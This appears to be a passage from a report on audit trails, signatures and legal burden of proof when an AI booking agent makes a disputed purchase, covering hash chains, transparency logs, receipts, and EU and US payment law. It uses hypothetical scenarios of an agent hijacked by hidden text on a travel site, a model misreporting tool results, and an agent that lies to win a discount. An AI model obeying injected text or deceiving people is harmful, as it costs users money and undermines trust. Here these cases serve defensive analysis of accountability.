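The terms in American Express' *The next generation of commerce* are narrower than that example suggests. The protection covers only the company's US credit cards, and the cardholder must first try to return the purchase where possible. American Express may also reject a claim if the intent was "subjective or non-verifiable", giving "best" and "really nice" as examples.

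"Cheapest" is less subjective than "best", because anyone with a complete list of fares can find the lowest. The published terms don't mention "cheapest". If the agent sent American Express only "Tokyo, Tuesday, at most USD 1,500", the USD 1,400 ticket matched the approved intent, so there was no error to cover. If the agent also sent "cheapest", the shopper has a good argument that it made a mistake, but they may need evidence that the USD 847 seat was still on sale at three in the morning.

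## What can an audit trail establish, and what can it not?

The agent's search results from 3 a.m. would show that the USD 847 seat was still on sale, if the operator saved them and hasn't edited them since. Operators keep such records in audit trails, or logs. But the operator controls the log and has an interest in the outcome of this dispute.

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) describes a tamper-evident log as one that links each entry to an identity, a decision and a time, and lets an auditor detect later changes, deletions and gaps. The usual logging techniques provide only some of these properties.

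### A chain of three entries

Suppose the operator's log of the overnight purchase has three entries:

| Entry | Time | Content |
| --- | --- | --- |
| e<sub>1</sub> | 22:40 | The user asks for the cheapest flight to Tokyo next Tuesday, up to USD 1,500 |
| e<sub>2</sub> | 03:00 | The search returns a direct flight at USD 847 and one with a nineteen-hour stopover at USD 1,400 |
| e<sub>3</sub> | 03:01 | The sub-agent charges USD 1,400 to the stored card |

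A hash chain links each entry to the one before it. The software hashes an opening record to get ℓ<sub>0</sub>, then computes

ℓ<sub>1</sub> = H(e<sub>1</sub> ‖ ℓ<sub>0</sub>), ℓ<sub>2</sub> = H(e<sub>2</sub> ‖ ℓ<sub>1</sub>), ℓ<sub>3</sub> = H(e<sub>3</sub> ‖ ℓ<sub>2</sub>).

If the operator later deletes the USD 847 fare from e<sub>2</sub>, the edited entry no longer produces ℓ<sub>2</sub>. An auditor who recomputes the links will find the first mismatch there. Removing or reordering entries also breaks the chain.

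However, computing a hash requires no secret, so the operator can edit e<sub>2</sub>, recompute ℓ<sub>2</sub> and ℓ<sub>3</sub>, and present a chain with no mismatches. The chain is good evidence only if someone else has a copy of ℓ<sub>3</sub> or has signed it. If the payment service received ℓ<sub>3</sub> shortly after the charge, the final value of the operator's new chain will differ from the service's copy.

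An outside copy protects only the entries that came before it. An operator that sends out its latest link every midnight has 21 hours to rewrite an entry made at 3 a.m. It could also drop e<sub>3</sub> and present the first two entries as the whole log, unless an outsider knows that a third link existed.

### Public logs and outside clocks

A transparency log is a public record that anyone can check and that should only grow. It combines its entries into a Merkle tree, as the SPICE draft does for agents' messages, so a short proof can show that the log includes a particular entry. Another can show that today's log still contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order.

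The log's host could still show the shopper one version and the bank another. To prevent this, independent witnesses sign the root of the tree, and each witness first checks that the new root extends the last one it signed. The shopper and the bank can then rely on the same signed root.

An outside timestamping service signs a hash of the record and the current time. This proves that the record existed by then, but not that anyone wrote it when the event happened. If an agent made a purchase at three in the morning, the operator could write a false account of it at nine and get a valid timestamp a minute later. The six-hour delay would be suspicious only if the operator normally gets its timestamps promptly.

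Outside clocks also help when someone steals a signing key, because the thief can put any date on a forged record. In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) therefore proposes using the transparency log's time, rather than the signer's, to decide whether a key was still valid.

### Unaltered, complete, true and attributable

Even a log with perfect hashes and timestamps can mislead. For use as evidence, its entries need four separate properties.

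| Property | How the flight log could lack it | What could expose the problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unaltered | The operator deletes the USD 847 fare after the complaint | A hash chain, with a link that someone else holds |
| Complete | The agent buys a second ticket and nobody logs it | A record from another party, such as the payment service |
| True when written | The software logs "any flight up to USD 1,500" when the user typed "cheapest" | Evidence from the source, such as the user's signature on the sentence |
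| Attributable | The entry names the user, but the agent was using a shared account | Separate keys for each writer, and a record of who controls them |

Hashing secures only the first property. If a hijacked agent skips an entry, there is nothing to hash, and if the operator's software writes a false entry, the hash preserves it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) points to a similar distinction in the financial auditing standard ISA 315, which separates whether recorded events happened from whether every event was recorded.

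Who writes the log therefore matters as much as how it is protected. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the software that runs the agent signs a receipt for every tool call. If the model tells the user that a search returned five results and the receipt records three, the system catches the error. Receipts help against a model that makes things up but not against a dishonest operator, because the operator runs the software that signs them.

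Attribution has a similar weakness. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for controlling agents' actions, requires each signed receipt to name the human principal, the service account, the agent and its permissions. However, the human named is the one the software identified as the principal, and that identification may be wrong.

### One missing approval

Few public accounts describe a real dispute that an agent's log settled. Zhao works through a hypothetical case in which a firm states that "a person approves every external email" its agent sends. To make this claim checkable, Zhao first specifies the exact policy, the period, the records needed to decide it, who writes each record, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The auditor then compares three logs: the agent's own, the authorization server's log of approvals, and the mail gateway's log of deliveries.

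For one email, the three logs are consistent. A user approved that attachment for that recipient, and the gateway delivered it four seconds later. For a second email, the agent's log contains a confirmation from its chat window, but the authorization server has no matching approval. This one exception contradicts the firm's claim about the whole month. For a third email, the agent's log contains no reference to an approval, and the firm has lost the server's log for that hour, so the auditor can't determine whether a user approved it.

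The verdict on the second email holds only if the approval log is complete, because a missing approval proves little when the log has gaps. Likewise, if a user denies approving the Tokyo payment, the bank's lack of an approval record supports the denial only if the bank's records are complete. The verdict also doesn't show that the user didn't want the email sent. According to Zhao, even a complete set of records can't establish what the user understood or intended.

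To support the firm's claim that a person approved everything, the auditor would have to match every outgoing email with an approval. One counterexample in the logs is therefore enough to disprove the claim, but proving it requires a complete record that the agent doesn't write.

### What agent non-repudiation guarantees

*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* defines agent non-repudiation to include completeness. A designation *D*, fixed in advance, selects the actions whose existence, content and order nobody can later deny. If *D* covers tool calls, both the search and the charge must have entries.

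The log is complete "by construction" if no designated action can take effect before its entry is in the log. The paper's software, K-Veritas, puts a recording hook where the agent calls its tools, because a bug or a dishonest operator could skip an entry if the agent were told to log its own actions. An outside server signs both the opening record, which fixes *D*, and the last link of the chain. For the flight, the hook would have to write e<sub>3</sub> before the payment request could be sent.

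This guarantee is only as broad as *D*. If the designation covers payments but not searches, the log won't contain the USD 847 fare.

What an audit trail can establish also depends on who controls the computer. The paper concedes that an observer running as ordinary software can't defend against a compromised operating system or malicious firmware. An operator in a dispute with a customer often administers that operating system, so it could disable the hook or make a purchase outside the recorded session. The definition rules out denials by the operator, but software on the operator's own machine can't fully guarantee that.

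The outside server receives only hashes. This protects the user's data, but the server cannot check whether an entry is true and will sign it either way. Anyone who steals the server's signing key can also produce validly signed records of events that never happened.

### Records signed by the service that received the request

The payment service knows what it was asked to charge, and it isn't under the operator's control. Figuera's protocol, Sello, uses such services as witnesses:

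1. The agent's access token contains a public encryption key that belongs to the agent's owner. The token issuer's signature stops the agent from substituting another key.
2. The agent sends the token with its request to the payment service.
3. The payment service writes a receipt with the type of action, the result, the time, and hashes of the request and the response.
4. It encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, signs it with its own key, and publishes it in a transparency log.
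5. The owner uses a hash of the token to find the receipt, then verifies and decrypts it.

If the agent bought a second ticket and the operator left the purchase out of the log, the owner would find a receipt with no matching log entry. The operator couldn't forge or edit receipts without the payment service's key. Most of the rival schemes Figuera reviews lack this independence, because the agent, its platform or a gateway on the operator's side signs the record. One exception is Signet, in which the server that provides a tool also signs its responses.

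An action leaves no receipt if it never reaches a participating service, and a service that colludes with the operator can sign a false one. Figuera acknowledges that services currently have no reason to issue receipts. Payments may be an easier case, since AP2 already has merchants and payment processors sign them.

For the Tokyo shopper, the most useful receipt would come from the fare search. But a Sello receipt contains only a hash of the results, so someone must also keep the results. If the operator claims to have lost them, no one can recover the USD 847 fare from the hash. And the user's original sentence may never reach an outside service, in which case no receipt covers it.

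Sello also assumes that the token names the right owner. If a travel site issues its own tokens, it could put in its own encryption key instead of the customer's, and the customer couldn't read the receipts.

### Logs inside secure hardware

A trusted execution environment, or secure enclave, protects the code and data inside it even from the machine's owner. Remote attestation lets an outsider check cryptographically which code the enclave is running. Enclaves with remote attestation could close some of the gaps in K-Veritas, whose developers plan to add hardware-backed attestation.

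For the flight, the operator could put the logging software and the key for signing payment requests inside the protected area. The software would sign a request only after adding an entry to the log. If the payment service accepted only requests signed with that key, an administrator couldn't pay for the flight without creating a log entry.

The agent's model wouldn't have to run inside this hardware too. Running it there would protect more of the process, but *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) calls adapting the hardware to language-model agents a significant engineering challenge, because the agents need a lot of memory, their outputs vary, and they produce text as a stream.

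Protected code still relies on outside input. If the operator's web server changes "cheapest" to "any" before passing the request to the hardware, the hardware will log the wrong word. The operator also controls the disk, so it could delete the log or restore an older copy. As before, detecting either requires an outsider who holds a recent link.

### What a good trail would settle about the ticket

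Suppose the user's phone signed the sentence in e<sub>1</sub>, the fare service signed the results in e<sub>2</sub>, and the payment service signed a receipt for e<sub>3</sub>. These records would largely settle whether the purchase fits the instruction. They would show that the user asked for the cheapest flight, that the USD 847 seat was on the list at 03:00, and that the agent paid USD 1,400 a minute later. The signed mandates could not show this, because they don't include the fares the agent rejected.

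The log could also help an auditor check the delivery claim if it included the text that the sub-agent received, because the auditor could compare that text with the signed sentence.

It would help much less with the other claims. The phone's signature, not the log, establishes that the user's key signed the sentence, and neither shows what the user meant. The log also can't establish why the agent picked the more expensive flight. If e<sub>2</sub> contains hidden text promoting that flight, an investigator can suspect that the text influenced the choice, but even re-running the model from the log may not isolate the cause.

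### How deployed systems stand

Few agents produce evidence of this quality. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 prominent systems, found that only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent cryptographically signed its web requests. The signature identifies the agent but not the user. The Index also found that ten systems gave detailed traces of their actions, while twelve offered either no usage monitoring or only a notice when users reached a limit.

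The Index describes systems as of 2025, and more agents may sign their requests now. But Stojan (2026), in *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?*, reports a similar result for the third quarter of 2026. The security company Arkose Labs found that 97.7% of the agent sessions it classed as legitimate carried no verified statement of what the agent was or whom it represented.

An often-quoted figure is that 28% of organisations can trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in every environment. Strata Identity's *CSA Survey Report 2026* (2026) and Surapani and colleagues use that wording, but the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), which ran the survey, refers to tracing actions to "a human or system". If the Alliance's wording is more accurate, the share that can trace an action to a person may be well below 28%. The survey covered 285 IT and security professionals in September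 and October 2025. Strata, which sells identity software, paid for it and helped write the questions.

Later surveys asked different questions, so they don't show a trend:

| Source | Finding |
| --- | --- |
| Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) | 68% can't clearly tell agents' activity from people's |
| Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?*, on the same survey | 43% run agents under shared or generic accounts, and 31% under a human user's identity |
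| Stojan, on an Arkose Labs survey from February 2026 | 26% of 300 business leaders are very confident they could prove that an agent caused an incident |
| Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* | 84% of 1,100 decision-makers claim visibility into their AI systems' access, but only 49% can see and audit every action |

These figures are all respondents' opinions of their own organisations, and none of the surveys tested whether respondents could reconstruct a disputed action. The drop from 84% to 49% suggests that answers to the general question are too favourable. The figures on accounts matter most for attribution, because even a complete and unaltered log may not distinguish a person from an agent that uses their identity.

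Agents' logs are often easy to change. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) finds that most agents use a simple text-based log file, which a malicious tool can overwrite. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten runtimes and found that a third party couldn't verify any of their approval records. The Model Context Protocol, the most common standard for connecting agents to tools and data, still has no built-in standard for tracing or logging, although Duraphe, in *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents*, credits the protocol's July 2026 release with better control over which agents can reach which systems.

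### What the rules require

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording ..." throughout their lifetime. After a postponement, the requirement applies from 2 December 2027 to systems used in listed areas such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. Providers must also keep the logs and make them available to authorities.

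A flight-booking agent probably isn't high-risk under these rules. Surapani and colleagues point out that even in the listed areas, the Act exempts some systems that perform narrow or preparatory tasks. Where it applies, the Act requires traceability but doesn't prescribe hash chains, outside witnesses or any other design. Zhao adds that Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim, so a provider could comply and still be unable to prove who approved a payment.

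In the United States, NIST's catalogue of security controls already includes protecting audit records from unauthorised changes and deletion. According to Surapani and colleagues, NIST's February 2026 concept paper on agent identity names non-repudiation and the integrity of audit trails as gaps, and calls for logs that the agents themselves can't tamper with. *AI Identity* notes that the concept paper gives no guidance on how to build such logs. A separate US initiative that began the same month is working on standards for agents.

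The IETF is also drafting AIMS, a framework for authorising agents. Zhao reports that it requires tamper-evident audit records but that its minimum list of fields leaves out an action's arguments. An entry could meet that minimum by recording that the agent asked to charge a card, without the amount or the payee. AIMS creates no legal duty.

### Keeping a trail without exposing the user

A more complete log contains more personal information. The record of a single trip could include the user's messages, passport number, card details and reasons for travelling. Surapani and colleagues warn that such logs are high-value targets and recommend encrypting sensitive fields, restricting access and limiting how long companies keep the data.

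However, deleting personal data can destroy the evidence. In *HDP*, for example, removing the user's details from a token invalidates its first signature. A hash chain over full entries has the same problem, because nobody can recompute an entry's hash after part of the entry is deleted.

Salted commitments avoid this. Instead of chaining the entry itself, the software chains *c*<sub>j</sub> = H(*r*<sub>j</sub> ‖ e<sub>j</sub>), where *r*<sub>j</sub> is a fresh random salt, and stores the entry and salt elsewhere:

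ℓ<sub>j</sub> = H(*c*<sub>j</sub> ‖ ℓ<sub>j−1</sub>)

The operator can later delete the entry and its salt, and an auditor can still verify the rest of the chain, but nobody can then prove what the entry contained. An operator could delete the fare list, citing privacy, just before the shopper complains, so the shopper should receive a copy of the entries and salts at purchase.

If the software commits to each field separately, with its own salt, the parties can also choose which fields to reveal, which is called selective disclosure. The shopper could open the fares and the amount for the card company while keeping the passport number hidden. If the operator opened the USD 1,400 fare but not the USD 847 one, the card company would see an unopened commitment and could ask what it contained.

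With a zero-knowledge proof, the operator could prove that the price paid was the lowest in the committed list without revealing any of the fares. The proof would still be valid if the software had left a cheaper seat off the list, because it covers only what the software recorded.

None of these methods hides the pattern of activity. *AI Identity* points out that each check leaves a trace of who asked for it and when, and that together these traces show in detail what an organisation's agents do. Investigators need to link events across services and over time, but privacy requires keeping them unlinked, and the paper finds no current framework that achieves both.

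Sello's public log can reveal which services an agent used, even though the receipts are partly encrypted. The readable part of each receipt identifies the service's signing key and contains a hash of the agent's token. Anyone watching the log could see that the same token was used with an airline and a payment service at three in the morning, though not the price or the destination. Using a new token for each service would hide the connection from outsiders, but the owner would have to keep a record of every token to find the receipts.

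## Who has to prove what when a user denies an action?

Courts and banks have to decide who pays, but they rarely get a complete record of what an agent did, and even a complete record leaves some doubt. In law, the burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is unclear. If a shopper denies approving a USD 847 charge for a flight and the evidence is evenly balanced, the shopper gets the money back if the bank has the burden, but has to pay if the burden is the shopper's. In a civil case, the party with the burden usually has to show only that its account is more likely than not to be true.

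Rules of attribution determine who counts as having done something. An employee's signature can commit a company to a contract that no director has read, and a similar rule can commit a user to a purchase they never saw.

### The right to deny a signature

Lawyers objected to the engineers' idea of non-repudiation long before AI agents existed. McCullagh and Caelli (2000), in *Non-repudiation in the digital environment*, point out that in law, people can always deny a signature, either by saying it is forged or by saying it is genuine but was improperly obtained. If they say it is forged, whoever relies on the signature has to prove that it isn't. Under some technical definitions, however, nobody can later refute a valid digital signature. Slaw's *The Myth of Non Repudiation* (2012) attributes this ambition to engineers and the marketing staff of signature vendors, and notes that some designers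 tried to express it with a single bit in the code.

McCullagh and Caelli object that a virus may have stolen the private key. A witness can watch a person sign a paper document, but the company that certifies a public key isn't there when someone uses the matching private key, so it can't act as a witness.

McCullagh and Caelli also criticise an earlier model law from UNCITRAL, the UN's trade law body, which, as they read it, makes the supposed signer prove the forgery. Australia rejected that approach and kept the rule for paper signatures. They find both rules unsatisfactory when people sign on ordinary computers, because the key's owner can't prove that a virus used it and the other side can't prove that none did. They want people to sign on trusted devices, like the separate PIN pad attached to an untrusted cash register.

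English law on cheques shows how a burden of proof can work without perfect evidence. A bank that pays a forged cheque must refund its customer, however good the forgery and however careful the bank was. Bohm, Brown and Gladman (2000), in *Electronic Commerce*, see this as an advantage because the bank can choose how closely to check each signature at its own risk. It may ignore the signatures on small cheques and telephone the customer about a large one. But a customer can't win just by denying the signature. If it looks genuine under close examination, the customer will probably need evidence of their own, and will sometimes lose even though the signature is forged. Banks ran current accounts successfully even though professional document examiners misattributed 6.5% of documents in the trials that Bohm and colleagues cite.

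### Phantom withdrawals

Cash machines changed this balance because the main evidence came from the bank's own computers. Customers who denied making a withdrawal were in theory liable for at most £50 unless they had been grossly negligent. In practice, Bohm and colleagues write, banks tended to assume their systems were sound, so anyone who disputed a withdrawal must have been careless with the PIN or colluded in fraud. Either conclusion removed the £50 limit.

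One of these customers was a police constable who asked for a refund of withdrawals he said he hadn't made. His bank insisted that nobody else could have made them, and a court convicted him of attempted fraud. The trial revealed that the bank changed its cash machine software as often as twice a week, with no independent checks. An appeal court overturned the conviction after the bank refused to give the defence evidence about its systems. He had been suspended from his job in the meantime.

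Some banks also used their contracts to decide who was responsible for disputed instructions. The terms of Egg, an online bank, made customers responsible for instructions sent with their security details, even if someone else had sent them, and made Egg's records of internet instructions conclusive "unless there is a clear mistake". Froomkin's *Article 2B as Legal Software for Electronic Contracting* questioned draft US rules that would ordinarily have made consumers liable when others used their digital signatures fraudulently.

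The company behind a booking agent could write a similar clause today, making its own logs conclusive proof of what the user asked for. EU consumer law's list of terms that may be unfair includes those that restrict a consumer's evidence or move a burden of proof onto them. This gives the user a good argument against the clause, though not every such clause is invalid.

### What a recorded payment proves in the EU

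Under Article 72 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2015/2366* (2015), usually called PSD2, if a customer denies authorising a payment, their bank must prove that it authenticated the payment, recorded it accurately and had no technical breakdown. A record of the card or app being used isn't necessarily enough to prove that the customer authorised the payment, or that they were fraudulent or grossly negligent. To prove fraud or gross negligence, the bank must provide supporting evidence.

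In terms of the five claims, the bank can prove the key claim and still fail on the person claim.

The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, unless it suspects the customer of fraud. The customer can lose up to EUR 50 if someone used a lost or stolen card, and the full amount if the customer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. If the bank didn't require strong authentication, such as a fingerprint on a registered phone, the customer bears the loss only if they acted fraudulently.

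A payment counts as authorised if the customer consented to it in the form they agreed with their bank. If the bank's terms treated any signature from the customer's registered agent as consent, the bank could argue that the customer had authorised whatever the agent signed. The directive was written for people who press a button or enter a code, and it has no rule for how a court should treat such a clause.

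A shopper who wakes up to an unwanted ticket can't cancel the payment either. Under Article 80 (EUR-Lex, the EU's database of laws), customers generally can't revoke a card payment once they have consented to it, so the shopper has to get the money back from someone afterwards.

### The new Payment Services Regulation

A regulation that will replace much of PSD2 is almost complete. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, reached a political agreement in November 2025, and the Council adopted the text by 27 votes to none on 29 October 2026 (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). A Parliament committee approved it on 1 December. The final vote is due on 14 December, and most of the rules will apply 21 months after the regulation enters into force, which would be in late 2028 (The Portugal Brief, *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back*, 2026).

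The best-known change concerns fraudsters who pose as a customer's own bank. If one of them manipulates a consumer into paying, the bank must refund the full amount, provided the consumer reports the fraud to the bank and the police. The bank can refuse only if it has objective reasons to suspect the consumer of fraud or gross negligence, and it must ask for the consumer's account before finding gross negligence.

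This will rarely help someone whose booking agent has been hijacked. Hidden text on a travel site is usually written to look like a seller's message or an instruction, not a message from the user's bank. Even if it did look like a message from the bank, it would have manipulated the agent, and a court would have to decide whether that counts as manipulating the consumer.

A change in Article 83 of the agreed text from the Council of the EU (2026) could matter more. It requires both the payer's bank and the payee's bank to screen payments for fraud. If the payer's bank can't show the payer that both did so, it must refund the payment, unless the payer acted fraudulently. As written, this applies whether or not the payer authorised the payment. A shopper whose agent paid a fake reseller could therefore ask for evidence of the screening without proving what the hidden text did to the agent.

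### Qualified signatures

Under eIDAS, the EU's regulation on electronic identity and signatures, a court can't reject an electronic signature as evidence just because it is electronic. A "qualified" signature has the same legal effect as a handwritten one. To make one, the signer needs a certificate from a supervised provider and an approved device that protects the private key.

National laws differ on who has to prove a forgery, even though a qualified electronic signature is legally equivalent to a handwritten one. German law treats a valid qualified signature as authentic unless the supposed signer presents facts that raise serious doubts. Italian law presumes that the holder used the signing device unless the holder proves otherwise. If malware on an Italian user's phone signed the Tokyo instruction, the user might have to prove that the malware was there.

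Signatures made with passkeys or with agents' request-signing keys generally aren't qualified signatures. EU countries are due to offer digital identity wallets by the end of 2026, and people will be able to make qualified signatures with them free of charge for private purposes. An operator could ask its customers to sign their instructions this way. The operator would get much stronger evidence, and some customers would face a heavier burden of proof than they do now when they press "confirm".

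eIDAS also helps with logs. A qualified timestamp creates a presumption that the date is accurate and the data unaltered, so someone who says that the operator backdated the log would have to prove it. The presumption doesn't cover whether the entry was true when the operator wrote it.

### Handing over the card in the United States

In the United States, Regulation E covers debit card payments and other electronic transfers from consumers' accounts. The bank has to prove that a disputed transfer was authorised. If it can't, a customer who reports a lost or stolen card within two business days loses at most USD 50. The limit rises for customers who wait longer, but the bank can't raise it on the grounds that a customer was careless.

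But the definition of an unauthorised transfer has an exception that matters for agents. It excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer gave the card, code or other means of access, until the consumer tells the bank that this person no longer has permission. Under the official commentary, the consumer is fully liable if, for example, a family member or co-worker who was given access goes beyond what the consumer allowed.

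Giving a debit card to an agent looks a lot like giving it to a co-worker. If a court agrees, the consumer pays even when the agent ignores their instructions. But Regulation E refers to a "person", meaning a human being or an organisation, and software is neither. A bank would probably argue that the consumer gave the card to the agent's provider. The consumer could reply that they gave the card to no one and only used a tool that malfunctioned. The regulation's commentary also treats a transfer as unauthorised if a thief obtained the means of access through fraud, but someone who hijacks an agent with hidden text may never obtain the card number.

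Credit cards follow different rules. Cardholders generally lose no more than USD 50 to unauthorised use, and the card issuer has the burden of proof. But use counts as authorised if the person using the card had "apparent authority", meaning the cardholder's own conduct gave others good reason to believe that person could act for the cardholder. Cardholders can also dispute charges for goods that they didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that speakers at a banking conference in November discussed this difference between the two kinds of card. A New York enforcement attorney there argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, but neither set of card rules requires this.

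### Is the agent's act the user's act?

The payment rules settle disputes between customers and banks. In the United States, a separate law, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, addresses whether the user has a contract with the airline. Every state except New York has adopted it in some form. The Act defines an electronic agent as an automated means that acts without a person reviewing each step, and such agents can form a contract even if no human knew about it.

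The Act attributes an electronic record to a person "if it was the act of the person", and its official comments treat an electronic agent as the person's tool. Anyone can prove that the act was the person's "in any manner", including by showing how well a security procedure works. A signed mandate or delegation chain is useful evidence, but a court can also consider ordinary facts, such as whether the user boarded the plane.

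The Act lets an individual undo an error they made while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, such as typing 11 tickets instead of 1 on a website that offers no chance to correct it. This rule doesn't apply if the user's own agent makes the error, so the user has to rely on the ordinary law of mistake.

Unless the parties have agreed on another method, UNCITRAL's 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. But the other party can't rely on the action if the user couldn't reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known this.

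This distinction works well for the flight. A reseller that planted hidden text can't enforce the sale, because it knows that the user didn't expect to buy from it. An honest airline that sells a USD 1,400 ticket at three in the morning has no reason to suspect a mistake, so it can enforce the sale. However, a model law has no force until a country enacts it, and even then somebody must prove who planted the text.

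### Logs in court

Courts accept machine records fairly readily. Under US federal rules, a qualified person can certify in writing that a system produces accurate records, or that a copy has the same hash as the original, and the other side then has to object if it wants a live witness. A court can still exclude a business record if the way it was made suggests it isn't trustworthy. Hash chains and outside timestamps make it harder to argue that a log is untrustworthy, but an operator can offer an ordinary text file as evidence without them if someone can vouch for it.

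After admitting a log as evidence, a court still has to decide how much to believe it, and British courts have made terrible mistakes in doing so. English law presumes that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. UK courts convicted more than 900 people who ran local post offices, in cases that relied on an accounting system called Horizon. In 2019, the High Court found that Horizon had bugs that could create false shortfalls. The accused had faced much the same problem as the police constable, because the evidence that could have helped them was in someone else's computer.

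An analysis of why an agent acted would face more scrutiny than a log. The operator might rerun the model without a web page the agent had read, and claim that the result shows whether the page caused the purchase. Such an analysis is closer to an expert's opinion than to a record, so the other side can challenge the method. In 2025, US judicial rule-makers proposed holding some machine-generated evidence to the standard for expert witnesses when no expert presents it.

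As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on whether a consumer has to pay for a purchase that a language-model agent got wrong. The closest cases concern other kinds of software. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's wrong advice about refunds on bereavement fares, rejecting the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The case concerned a company's statements to a customer, and small-claims decisions like this one don't bind other courts, but it suggests that operators may have trouble avoiding liability by blaming their software.

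In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), trading programs exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price. The platform reversed the trades, but Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled that it had no right to. To determine whether anyone had knowingly taken advantage of a mistake, the majority looked at what the programmer knew when writing the software, because the program did only what it had been programmed to do. This approach fits a language model badly, because nobody at the agent's provider decided which airline to choose or wrote code that made the choice inevitable.

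### Three disputes over the flight

In these examples, the shopper is a consumer who paid by debit card. The answers about hijacking and misreading are predictions, since no court has tested them.

| What the shopper says | Who probably bears the loss in the EU | Who probably bears it in the US | What the evidence has to prove |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "I never asked for a flight" | The bank, or the seller's side if it skipped strong authentication | The bank, apart from a small sum, unless the shopper had given the agent the card | Key and person |
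| "Hidden text hijacked my agent" | The shopper if the purchase was within the signed limits, otherwise the bank | The shopper, unless a court treats the hijacker as having made the transfer | Fit, to hold the shopper to the limits; cause, to blame the hijacker |
| "It misread my request" | The shopper, unless the agent's provider has to pay | The shopper, with the same exception | Key, delivery and fit, proved by the shopper |

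In the first dispute, a valid signature gives the bank a decent case, and records of the phone being unlocked and of the approval page would make it much stronger. The result in the US could change if the shopper had linked their card to an agent that then bought a ticket nobody asked for. The bank could compare the agent to the co-worker who exceeds their authority. An EU bank would find that argument harder to make, because storing a card isn't the same as consenting to a payment.

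A shopper whose agent was hijacked may be telling the truth about the cause, but the bank may not have to consider it. If the shopper signed "any seller, up to USD 1,500" and the fake reseller charged USD 1,400, the bank can say that the shopper authorised the charge. The shopper does better with a simpler argument. If the ticket never arrives, for example, they can dispute the charge for non-delivery, and the bank can try to recover the money from the reseller's side. Proof of the hijacking becomes important if the shopper sues the agent's provider for building an agent that was too easy to hijack.

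When an agent misreads an instruction, the usual roles reverse and the shopper wants to prove what they said, because the word "cheapest" is the best evidence of the agent's mistake. A signed copy of the instruction helps, as does a log showing that the agent received it and saw the USD 847 fare. But the airline delivered the ticket it sold and the bank paid the seller it was told to pay, so the shopper will probably need to pursue the provider under its contract, which may limit what the provider has to pay.

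PSD2 also lets customers who approve a card payment without fixing the exact amount ask for a refund within eight weeks if the charge was higher than they could reasonably have expected. The bank can require them to prove this. A shopper who signed a limit of USD 1,500 will have trouble arguing that a charge of USD 1,400 was unexpected, although they could point out that they had asked for the cheapest fare.

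Europe's new product liability rules don't cover money an agent spent on the wrong ticket. They treat software as a product and apply to products sold from 9 December 2026. They cover injury, damaged property and destroyed personal data, so a person whose agent deleted their family photographs might have a claim.

Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, lists five parties who could bear the loss when an agent stays within its budget but buys the wrong thing: the user, the agent's provider, the merchant, the platform that ranked the options and the payment company. Wagman writes that no rule decides among them. This is a little too strong, because existing rules settle much of the question between the user and the bank. But it fairly describes the position between the user and the agent's provider, where most disputes about misread instructions belong.

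### Who gains from stronger proof

For decades, merchants have wanted better evidence of who placed an order. When a cardholder denies an online purchase, the bank often takes the money back from the merchant, who can seldom prove who made it. Bohm and colleagues described this in 2000 as a serious risk for small companies selling online services. A signature from the shopper's own phone would let an airline defend a sale against a customer who flew to Tokyo and then denied booking the ticket.

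Signed requests also help honest users. Without them, a bank has to guess which customers are lying, and it may guess wrong about those with unusual spending or poor English.

However, the same signature can hurt a user whose key or display was compromised. When card companies proposed SET, a system of signed online payments, Bohm and colleagues warned that customers would probably lose the right to deny a payment that appeared to carry their authority. People notice when a plastic card is missing, but a thief can copy a key or misuse it remotely without leaving any sign. A bank that once had to explain a doubtful payment could point to a valid signature and leave the explanation to the customer.

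Better technology doesn't have to move losses this way. When card companies introduced chips, they made whichever business hadn't adopted them pay for certain kinds of fraud. This moved losses between banks and merchants and gave them a reason to buy better equipment, without making cardholders liable for forged cards. Wagman suggests this as a model for agents, along with asking which party could have prevented the harm most cheaply.

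Whoever designs an agent's approval page is best placed to keep it from misleading shoppers, and whoever chooses where to store the signing key is usually best placed to protect it. Shoppers control neither the page nor the key storage, though they can lock their phones and report them stolen. This is a good reason to treat a valid signature as strong evidence but let the shopper challenge it, as Article 72 does with payment records, and to make the company prove that its display and keys were sound.

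This means some people will lie and get refunds, and merchants will recover the money through higher prices. A company may also have to reveal details of its security systems to defend itself, which it will be reluctant to do. But a customer can't realistically challenge a record without seeing how the company produced it. The police constable won his appeal because the bank wouldn't let his lawyers examine how it produced its records.

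## Can people keep deniability by giving vague instructions?

The rules on proof mostly deal with users who deny what they said, but a user who gives a vague instruction doesn't need to deny it. If a user signs "get me the best price, I don't care how" and the agent lies to get a discount, the user can admit giving the instruction and still deny asking for a lie. A better signature doesn't help, because the user isn't disputing the signature.

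### Cheating by rule, by example and by goal

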